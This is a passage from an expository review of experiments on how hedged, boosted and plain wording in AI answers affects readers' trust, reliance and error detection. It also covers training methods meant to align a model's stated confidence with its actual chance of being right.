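Steyvers and colleagues gave their default explanations to separate groups, so the main experiment can't establish whether "sure" raises confidence or "not sure" lowers it. That requires a comparison with plain answers, which Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) made for hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any resources they liked. One group saw plain answers from a fictional AI search engine, and another saw no AI answers. Two more groups saw the same answers as the first, but with a hedge at the start of half of them. The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

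| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer, 1 to 5 | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in its answers, and made people more accurate. The differences for impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

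That conclusion has weaker support than the finding that hedges matter. When the researchers compared the two hedged groups, the only significant difference was that people who had seen first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future. When they compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges had the clearer effect on agreement, cutting it from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

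The gain in accuracy probably came from people relying less on the AI, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. People who had access to it did worse than people who looked things up for themselves. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

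With a more accurate AI, random hedges could do more harm than good. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If the AI is right with probability p, the average gain from a random hedge, in percentage points, is

8.4(1 − p) − 3.0p

This is zero when p is about 0.74. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the hedge would lead readers to give about two fewer correct answers in every 100. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives zero when p is about 0.57, and nine fewer correct answers in 100 for the AI that is right 90% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react the same way to hedges from a better AI.

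The hedges may also have affected how people read unhedged answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of people in the first-person group still got the question right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. An occasional "I'm not sure" may have reminded them that the system could be wrong even when it didn't hedge. But the figure for the impersonal group was 32.8%, so any such effect was limited to first-person hedges.

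### Boosted answers and plain ones

Kim and colleagues didn't test boosters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of wording. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, read an AI response, and then rated them again. They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

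A language model wrote an unmarked response and then added either hedges ("I'm not sure", "it is not clear") or boosters ("undoubtedly", "I am confident"), without changing the content. Each participant saw all three kinds of wording, with both low and high detail.

The researchers measured how far each response moved the reader towards the AI's position. If x is her rating before reading, y is her rating afterwards, and a is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, the shift is

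a(y − x)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, reads a response that supports it, and raises her estimate to 65%. Her belief has shifted by 35 points and reversed, because she now thinks the claim is more likely true than false. A move from 70% to 85% would be a shift of 15 points with no reversal.

| | Hedged | Unmarked | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
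| Reversals of opinion, compared with hedged | | significantly more | no significant difference |
| How much readers felt the AI influenced them, 0 to 100 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Responses after which belief moved away from the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

(The percentages in the last row follow from the paper's counts of such cases and about 2,432 responses of each kind.)

The hedged responses persuaded people less than the unmarked ones on every measure, which supports Kim and colleagues' result. The boosted responses were no more persuasive than the unmarked ones on any measure, and on average they changed readers' beliefs less.

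Wu and colleagues tested the unmarked and boosted responses against the hedged ones but not against each other, though their figures allow a rough comparison. In their statistical model, the shift was 5.84 points higher for unmarked responses than for hedged ones, and 3.42 points higher for boosted responses than for hedged ones, each with a standard error of 1.16. If the 2.42-point difference between these estimates has a similar standard error, it is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 4.7 points in favour of unmarked responses.

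This result is weak evidence that boosters reduce persuasion, because the comparison was unplanned and the interval nearly includes zero. It is better evidence that boosters don't add much persuasion. If "undoubtedly" made readers noticeably more convinced than a plain statement did, this experiment should have shown some sign of it.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know this. This separates the effect of wording from the effect of errors, but the factual task can't show how boosters affect belief in falsehoods. The share of participants' factual judgments that were correct rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's responses. Hedges kept people from learning something true in this experiment, while in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time, they protected people from mistakes.

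Xu, Song and Lee also found that sounding very sure didn't help. They had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with a language model assistant that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the assistant was accurate. The researchers describe the medium version as "expressed in plain text", which seems to mean that it had no boosters or hedges. If so, plain wording worked better than both boosted and hedged wording.

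Boosters might have an effect that measures of belief don't capture. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a single picture with a short moral scenario and a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had put an error in most of the explanations (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) and had given each one a hedged, neutral or confident tone.

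A confident tone had almost no effect on how much readers agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. But compared with a neutral tone, it lowered the odds that they would report an error in the reasoning by about 39%. For example, if 66% of readers would report an invented detail in a neutral explanation, about 54% would report it in a confident one.

An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked" its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This suggests that confident wording could make readers check answers less without making them any more convinced.

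This doesn't prove that boosters reduce scrutiny, for two reasons. First, the neutral versions used hedges such as "likely" and "suggests", so the experiment compared boosters with mild hedging rather than with plain statements. Second, the estimate combines flawed explanations with sound ones. About 15% of readers reported an error in a sound explanation, and a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without changing how well they read.

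Boosters also vary in strength. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on answers worded "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those worded "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. An average over all boosters could therefore understate the effect of strong ones. But Wu and colleagues used mostly strong boosters, so this can't easily explain their result.

### Many boosters and few

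Complaints about chatbot prose often concern repeated boosters, with "clearly" in one sentence, "undoubtedly" in the next and "without question" two lines later. The experiments above provide little evidence about the effect of this repetition. Wu and colleagues recorded whether a response contained boosters, not how many. Park and colleagues came closest to testing repetition, since they put markers into explanations with several steps, but they compared tones rather than numbers of markers.

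Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied the density of boosters in whole research papers, but their reviewers were language models, so the results don't show how people would react.

Steyvers and colleagues unintentionally varied the density of boosters when they varied the length of explanations. "I am sure that the answer is [A]" has one booster in about nine words, or 111 per 1,000. When the same phrase opens a 115-word explanation with no other boosters, the density is about 9 per 1,000. Across the experiment, readers were more confident in the longer explanations, so a higher density doesn't guarantee more belief. But the longer explanations also contained reasons, which could easily have had a larger effect than density.

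Repeated boosters could plausibly affect readers in at least three ways: each might add a little confidence, only the first might add any, or readers might start to discount them. Discounting would fit Conley and colleagues' suggestion that a witness who says "definitely" all the time devalues her other statements.

To decide between these possibilities, researchers could take one 500-word answer and write versions with zero, two and twelve boosters, keeping the facts and length the same. They would need to ask readers about individual claims as well as the whole answer, because a booster on one claim might make readers more sure of that claim, or more or less sure of the claims around it that have no boosters. They should also include false claims, to test whether boosters make readers more likely to believe them. Until someone does this, the idea that a high density of boosters misleads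 readers is a guess.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If hedges made people 10 points less confident in every answer, they might correct overconfidence but wouldn't help people pick out the errors. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the AUROC used earlier for wording, applied here to readers' estimates.

If a reader judges 40 answers, 22 correct and 18 incorrect, there are 22 × 18 = 396 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. By guessing, she would rank the correct answer higher in about 198 of them. With an AUC of 0.59, she does so in about 234, and with an AUC of 0.75 it would be 297.

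The table compares the confidence of readers who saw the default explanations with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

| Model | Readers' AUC | Model's AUC | Readers' calibration error | Model's calibration error |
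|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Readers of the default explanations were barely better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also badly overconfident. The explanations evidently left out much of the information in the models about which answers were likely to be wrong.

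The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions shown to participants, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were selected from. Readers who assumed the model was as accurate as usual would have looked more overconfident than they would in ordinary use. But this can't explain their poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, because AUC depends on how a reader ranks the answers, not on how high her estimates are overall.

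Readers were even worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers varied the stated confidence. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. This makes sense, because the prompts had assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to whether the answers were correct, so these phrases gave readers no useful information. Discrimination improved when the researchers kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

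*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which the effect of hedging also depended on where the hedges appeared. In it, 210 people read exchanges in which one partner told the other, a language model, which puzzle piece to place, then judged whether the model had placed the right one. When the model's messages were generic, ratings of correctness averaged 77.6 and were no higher for right placements than for wrong ones. When its messages were hedged, the average fell to 56.1, and right placements scored 27.7 points higher than wrong ones.

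In that version, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. In another version, they used the model's own uncertainty instead. Hedges appeared on about as many turns, but readers didn't get as good at spotting mistakes, because the model's uncertainty was only a weak sign of error. Readers seem to rely on hedges wherever they appear, so hedges help them find errors only when they are on answers that are likely to be wrong.

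### Length and detail as rival explanations

Readers might trust a chatbot's answers too much for reasons other than boosters, such as length. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations made readers more confident than short ones, and short ones more confident than none, whatever confidence the wording expressed. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.57 without an explanation and 0.54 with one, and the data favoured no difference.

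It is reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with good reasons. A reader who understands momentum can check an explanation of why two carts have the same velocity. These readers mostly couldn't check the explanations, and they may have taken the presence of one as a sign of knowledge, even though the model would also produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues also compared responses with different amounts of detail. Low-detail responses had one citation and one key fact, while high-detail ones had at least two of each and at least two statistics. The high-detail responses moved participants' beliefs a further 3.7 points towards the AI and more than doubled the odds of a reversal. These estimates are for hedged responses, but the effect of detail didn't differ significantly between wordings. Adding boosters to a plain response did not clearly make it more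 persuasive.

The experiment changed facts, citations, statistics and presumably length together, so it can't show which of them people found convincing. Facts and statistics can be genuine evidence, but a citation is evidence only if the source supports the claim. Research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can increase trust even when that support is weak. The paper also notes that experiments isolate one cue at a time, whereas people in real conversations meet many at once. A long, plainly worded answer with five citations may therefore produce more misplaced confidence than a short one containing "certainly", and counting boosters would then wrongly identify the short answer as the more dangerous.

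Detail doesn't always raise trust, however. In the puzzle experiment, more detailed messages lowered the average rating of correctness from 77.6 to 67.3, and right placements scored 16.8 points higher than wrong ones. Readers could presumably check the more detailed message against the instruction and notice any mismatch. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, readers had nothing comparable to check a physics explanation against, and extra sentences only made the answer look better supported.

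## How readers take plain statements and what they learn with use

Readers may gain little from a booster because they already take a plain statement as confident. Suppose a tourist asks a local where the station is and hears "It's on the left, past the church." The local hasn't claimed to be sure, but the tourist sets off without asking anyone else. The local could easily have said "I think" and didn't.

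Readers can reasonably take a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is right if the speaker hedges when unsure. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones have no hedge, so its plain answers are right 90% of the time. If it never hedged, its plain answers would be right 80% of the time. A reader who still expected 90% would be 10 percentage points too confident in every answer, even if none contained a booster.

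### Reliance on plain answers

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test how people take plain answers. In the game, an imaginary AI called Marvin helped with questions about the capitals of countries, such as Palau, whose capitals few people know. Each of 25 participants saw 106 questions with only the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Since the answer was hidden, they had little besides the wording to base their choice on.

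| Start of Marvin's reply | Share of the time people relied on it |
|---|---|
| Boosted, on average | 89% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| Plain, on average | 86% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| Hedged, on average | 10% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

If 100 people who behave like the average participant each read a plainly stated wrong answer, 86 would rely on it. Adding a booster would mislead about three more people, while adding a hedge would mislead about 76 fewer. On these figures, leaving out a hedge does about 25 times as much harm as adding an unneeded booster, so deleting every "certainly" from an assistant's answers would hardly help.

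The figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Participants could only choose to rely on an answer or look it up, so someone who gives a plain answer an 80% chance of being right and a boosted one 98% might rely on both. Equal reliance therefore doesn't prove that readers were equally confident in both answers, and the difference could matter to a patient who would take a drug at 98% but not at 80%. Choosing to look an answer up "later" also took no effort. People in a hurry would presumably accept more hedged answers than these participants did.

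### Longer texts and better-informed readers

In Park and colleagues' experiment with step-by-step moral explanations, a confident tone didn't raise agreement with the model, even though agreement averaged only 3.85 on a scale of 1 to 7 with a neutral tone and so had room to rise. This suggests that near-maximum reliance on plain answers isn't the only reason boosters add little.

Readers of longer texts can also trust an answer because they miss what is wrong with it. A missing step is hard to notice because, like a missing hedge, it leaves nothing on the page to see. Only 39% of Park and colleagues' participants reported an error when the explanation left out a necessary step, compared with 69% when it contradicted itself. Participants who missed an error agreed with the model about as much as those who read a sound explanation (4.08 and 4.21).

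In a long text, a hedge on one claim might make the unhedged claims around it seem more certain. Kim and colleagues' results show no sign of this across separate answers, but nobody seems to have tested it between claims within one long answer.

Both the Marvin game and Kim and colleagues' experiment used questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. In theory, boosters could have more effect on people who know something about the subject. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, thinks Sydney is the only other possibility, and sees an assistant write "It's Sydney." If she thinks plain answers are right 90% of the time, the probability she should now give to Sydney is

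(0.05 × 0.90)/(0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10)

or about 32%. If the assistant adds "definitely", and she thinks such answers are right 95% of the time, the probability rises to 50%. A reader with no idea of the capital would have moved only from 90% to 95%.

Experiments haven't shown this larger effect. Wu and colleagues' participants gave their own estimate before reading the AI's response, and unmarked responses still moved their beliefs most. This result may not apply to experts, because members of the public can have an opinion about a claim while knowing very little about it.

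### Fifty rounds with feedback

Zhou and colleagues also ran three versions of the game in which people could learn from experience. In each, 25 new participants saw Marvin's complete answers, chose whether to rely on them, and found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong.

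In the calibrated version, Marvin boosted its right answers and hedged its wrong ones. People quickly learned to follow the wording. They relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and 1% after about 20 rounds. Over all 50 rounds, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

In the other two versions, Marvin's wording was misleading for five of the first 20 answers and calibrated for the remaining 30.

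| Misleading wording | Right choices in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with boosters | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The 76% doesn't show much about the participants, since anyone who followed the wording would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%. The last 30 rounds are more informative because following the wording would have given a perfect score. In those rounds, people who had seen the overconfident errors made about four wrong choices, while people who had seen the misplaced hedges made fewer than one.

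In most of those four mistakes, participants probably failed to trust a correct answer. Every hedged answer in the overconfident version was wrong, and participants relied on 9% of them. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, when about 15 answers had hedges, it would account for only one or two of the mistakes. In the others, participants must have looked up boosted answers that were right. Misleading boosters can therefore make readers too doubtful as well as too confident.

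Under the game's rules, people should have kept relying on boosted answers even in the first 20 rounds. About 66% of those answers were right, so relying on one earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points. Outside the game, looking up those answers would be better if a wrong answer did more than about twice as much harm as a right one did good, as it easily could for a patient taking warfarin.

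The game was small and artificial, and the participants' pay didn't depend on their scores. The researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This may have removed some who were trying but misread the wording, which would make the learning look better than it was.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, ran a similar game with real money and with confidence given in percentages instead of words. In each of 60 rounds, people saw a simulated AI's answer to an invented question and its stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with stated confidence of 70% to 100%, and another saw five right answers with stated confidence of 10% to 40%. The remaining 45 rounds were ordinary.

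People who had seen the overconfident errors later bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no misleading figures. They also judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, against 89% in the other group. In a further experiment that varied the number of errors, people who saw five recovered most of their accuracy but not their willingness to bet. They judged 86% of answers correctly up to round 40 and 90% after it, close to the 92% accuracy of people who saw none, but their average bet stayed at about 5.4 cents.

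Underconfident errors also lowered people's later earnings in this game. People who had seen them later earned 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 after overconfident errors and 5.2 after neither. Results from both games suggest that a few confident mistakes have lasting effects, as they do when the speaker is human, but only the Marvin results suggest that people recover fully from misplaced hedges.

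### Whether regular users learn to discount a style

People who use a chatbot every day rarely find out whether each answer was right, so they may not learn as the players did. No study seems to have followed regular users of an assistant and measured how their reading of its hedges and boosters changes. The nearest evidence comes from shorter experiments and from surveys.

In *Rel-A.I* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested whether people adjust to a system's style. Each of 50 participants played the trivia game with two systems. Both systems used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 of their 30 answers. For the remaining ten, one used boosters and the other used hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time with the system that used boosters and 57% with the one that used hedges.

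This makes sense as another inference from what a speaker could have said. If a system often writes "I'm certain", then "I'm pretty sure" suggests it had some reason not to. But people still relied on the boosters themselves 95% of the time. They adjusted to the system's usual wording, and this would protect them from its errors only if the wording were a good guide to when it was wrong.

The five-point difference is also less certain than reported. The test appears to have treated 1,000 random resamples of each system's data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look statistically significant. With this corrected, the difference is about two standard errors from zero, so it could be real but is borderline.

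Participants rated the confident system more competent than the hesitant one (3.35 versus 2.45 out of 5), and more of them were willing to work with it again (74% versus 40%). Some users might therefore abandon an assistant that hedges before they learn whether its hedges are useful.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people revise their opinion of an AI's accuracy, though not of its wording. They reanalysed data from 240 people who each did 30 tasks involving grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67% of cases.

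An unchanged estimate isn't always a failure to learn. The researchers compared people with a benchmark that treats a prior opinion as if it rested on S earlier answers. If someone starts with an estimate p, then sees c right answers and f wrong ones, her new estimate should be

(Sp + c)/(S + c + f)

With S = 10 and p = 80%, one right answer should raise the estimate to about 82%, which many people would round back to 80%. One wrong answer should lower it to about 73%, which is harder to ignore. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and their changes were on average close to the benchmark. People can therefore learn from an AI's errors, but the individual changes are easy to miss.

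Surveys of ordinary users have produced mixed findings. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people in the German-speaking world, participants said they adjusted their expectations and checking habits with experience. They often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions unchecked, so they would not learn from any errors in those answers.

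*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users, while students who better understood how language models work trusted it less. Frequent use might build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT might use it more. The survey gives no sign that use alone makes people sceptical.

### Differences between languages

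Most of these experiments used English, but how much people rely on similar wording varies by language. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese play the trivia game in both languages, with 45 people in each group. To estimate the chance that a boosted answer is wrong and someone relies on it, they multiplied how often people relied on boosted answers by how often GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong.

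| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on boosted answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Chance that a boosted answer is wrong and someone relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Even in English, reliance on boosted answers was well below the 89% in Zhou and colleagues' game, so near-total reliance is not a general rule. But Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely more on plain answers than on boosted ones, which again suggests that boosters do little to increase reliance, even when it has room to rise.

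Part of the difference between languages comes from differences between the groups of speakers. The English figure averages all three groups. When the researchers compared each person's choices in the two languages, boosters had roughly the same effect in French as in English, so the French speakers were apparently more cautious in both languages. In the same comparison, people relied less on answers with boosters in German than in English, and more on answers with either boosters or hedges in Japanese. They also relied slightly less on plain answers in French and German than in English.

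The wording of the hedges may explain some of the Japanese result. GPT-4o's most common hedges in Japanese were versions of "I think it's X", while in English they were "It could be X" and similar phrases. In the Marvin game, people relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time and "It could be" only 8% of the time. If the Japanese hedges in the experiment were mostly versions of "I think it's", people may have relied on them more because they express less doubt.

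Terranova and colleagues' Japanese annotators heard less confidence in the most confident phrases than other annotators did, so it isn't clear that Japanese readers simply find AI answers more convincing. But a reader can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still rely on it, especially if her language often uses "I think" out of politeness.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest in Japanese, but their measure covers only boosted answers and does not account for how common these are. GPT-4o boosted 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones, so the risk averaged over all answers is about 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. It hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so it boosted at most 41%, and the risk is at most 4.8%. Averaged over all answers, the risk from boosted errors is therefore higher for German speakers than for Japanese speakers, although neither figure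 includes errors in plain answers.

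## Making the wording match the chance of being right

A hedge or booster helps readers only if it separates claims that are more likely to be right from claims that are less likely. Adding "probably" to every sentence in an assistant's answers would make readers less confident, but they still couldn't tell which sentences to doubt. Deleting every "certainly" would do little to protect them, because readers rely on plain statements almost as readily as on boosted ones.

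Suppose an answer makes ten claims and two are false. A reader gives a claim a 95% chance of being true if it is stated plainly, 80% if it includes "probably", and 40% if it includes "I'm not sure, but". She has time to check three claims and starts with any that sound more doubtful than the rest. The squared error in the table is the score used earlier for the two financial advisers. A lower score is better.

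| Wording | Calibration error | Squared error | False claims she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims plain | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.6 on average |
| "Probably" on all ten | 0 | 0.16 | 0.6 on average |
| "I'm not sure, but" on three, including both false ones | 0.06 | 0.07 | 2 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on three true ones | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0 |

If every claim is marked "probably", the reader's calibration error is zero, but she finds no more errors than she would with no hedges. If only three claims are hedged and they include both false ones, she is slightly miscalibrated but finds both errors. Hedging three true claims instead is worse than not hedging, because she spends her time checking those and trusts the two false ones.

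### A rule with two thresholds

An assistant that hedges selectively needs some way of identifying its doubtful claims. The obvious candidate is its internal confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues proposed a simple rule for putting this into words. If p is the model's internal confidence in an answer, and t1 and t2 are two thresholds, the explanation expresses

- low confidence ("I am not sure") if p is no higher than t1
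- medium confidence ("I am somewhat sure") if p is above t1 but no higher than t2
- high confidence ("I am sure") if p is above t2

With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, an answer with an internal confidence of 46% would get "I am somewhat sure".

The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the estimates for answers whose phrase happened to match it. For all three models, readers' calibration and discrimination in these estimates were closer to the model's own than with the default explanations.

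This isn't the same as testing the rule on people, because the participants had read a mix of matching and mismatched phrases. Users of a real system would see only matching ones and might come to rely on them more. The researchers also optimised the thresholds, though they report that the results were not particularly sensitive to the settings.

The rule did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Someone who learns that option C is doubtful still has to work out which other option is right, and these participants rarely knew enough to do so. The same warning could be more useful to a programmer who can run the code or a nurse who can look up the drug.

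### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the puzzle study, tested what happens when hedges don't perfectly match errors. One version hedged only the wrong turns, and another hedged turns where the model spread its probabilities widely over the available pieces. The table compares how often people accepted turns in each version with how often they accepted the same turns without hedges.

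| Who chose the turns | Turns | Accepted without hedges | Accepted in the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| Model's uncertainty | wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Model's uncertainty | right, hedged by mistake | 87% | 49% |
| Model's uncertainty | wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

The fall from 59% to 34% for wrong turns was statistically significant, but the small fall for correct turns was not. When the model's uncertainty determined the hedges, the fall for wrong turns was not significant either. Mistakenly hedging correct turns lowered their average rating from 82 to 59 out of 100, though the researchers report no significance test for this drop.

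When hedges were placed according to the model's uncertainty, 29 of the 42 (69%) fell on wrong turns and 13 on right ones. Random placement would have done nearly as well, because the model was wrong on about 64% of the turns in the study. If one reader judged each of the 42 hedged turns, the hedges would stop readers from accepting about five wrong moves and about five right ones.

Adding lookalike pieces to the board raised the model's error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its stated uncertainty. Part of the trouble was that the model often switched to a single lookalike, with almost as much confidence as it had shown in the right piece.

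### Training against a simulated listener

Other researchers have tried to train models to choose better wording themselves. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener would accept an answer as well as on whether it was right. Their method has five steps:

1. A model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with an instruction to express its confidence.
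2. A program deletes the answer itself from each response and leaves the surrounding words.
3. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the answer. It reads what is left and gives a probability of accepting it.
4. The researchers rank the responses. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects share first place, followed by right answers that it rejects. Wrong answers that it accepts come last.
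5. They use about 14,000 of these comparisons to train the first model with DPO.

The second step removes the answer because the listener tended to use its own knowledge even when told not to. Without the answer, it has to judge mostly by the wording.

Five online workers then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training. The researchers excluded questions to which the workers knew the answers. Before training, the workers accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers and 31 of 37 right ones. Afterwards, they accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers and 30 of 37 right ones. Nearly all the extra rejections were of wrong answers, which is the aim of selective hedging, but the test covered only five people and one small model.

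The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and became more emphatic when it was right. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and added "Duh". The researchers acknowledge that users might find this tone off-putting. The model also gave more details, especially in support of right answers. Details can inflate readers' confidence, but if a model adds them mainly when it is right, readers have a good reason to trust the answer more.

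Training also made the model decline to answer more often. On the trivia test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from under 1%. On a test about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

### Training on readers' forecasts

A listener who accepts or rejects a whole answer is little help with a long text, where some claims may be solid and others doubtful. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore judged a text by whether its readers then make calibrated forecasts, such as a doctor's forecast of a diagnosis after reading a case report.

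In the first stage of training, a model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merges them into one paragraph and words each claim more confidently the more often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph presents Alt-J as likely and Blur as a remote possibility. The first model then learns to write paragraphs like this directly.

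In the second stage, the model writes a new paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one that the paragraph favours is right with probability q. If the wording leads the reader to give it probability r, the average reward is

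q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)

With q = 0.7, this is −0.61 when the reader is 70% sure, −0.69 when she is 50% sure and −1.39 when she is 99% sure. The model does best when it leads her to the true probability, and much worse when it makes her far too confident.

The team trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with versions trained only to be accurate. People who read the new model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts, and the model was at least as accurate as the other versions. The training used trivia questions, but calibration also improved on biographies, which the training did not include.

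### Removing the reward for confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether the reward models that developers already use favor confident answers. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

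The researchers tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each comparison, so that it prefers high confidence on the answer that raters chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model as it is and changes the sum. A program removes the confidence score from an answer, obtains the reward R for the remaining text, and compares it with A, a running average of recent rewards. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

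R + 2(R − A)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average reward is 2. A reward of 3 becomes 3.8 if the stated confidence is 90% and 2.2 if it is 10%. A reward of 1 becomes 0.2 at 90% and 1.8 at 10%. Higher confidence therefore raises the final reward only for answers that are better than average.

Both corrections reduced calibration error compared with ordinary tuning. On a set of mathematics problems, the first cut Llama 3 8B's error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

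However, neither correction checks whether an answer is true. If raters like a false answer, perhaps because of its assertive wording, the model would still get a higher reward for claiming 90% confidence in it. The corrections also act on the confidence score at the end of an answer, so a model that learns to write "3 out of 10" there might still write "clearly" in the paragraph above.

### Matching words to internal confidence

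Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim for faithfulness, a match between the wording and the model's internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two from 2025. The prompting method from *MetaFaith* reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 51%. Training the model on simple sentence templates reduced its accuracy to 38% and produced repetitive hedges.

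Their method first teaches a model to put a confidence score after each sentence. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and scores that are close to the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimate from repeated answers. A separate model rewrites the response to replace the scores with suitable hedges. Because this step is separate, a developer could word the same scores differently for doctors and patients without retraining the first model.

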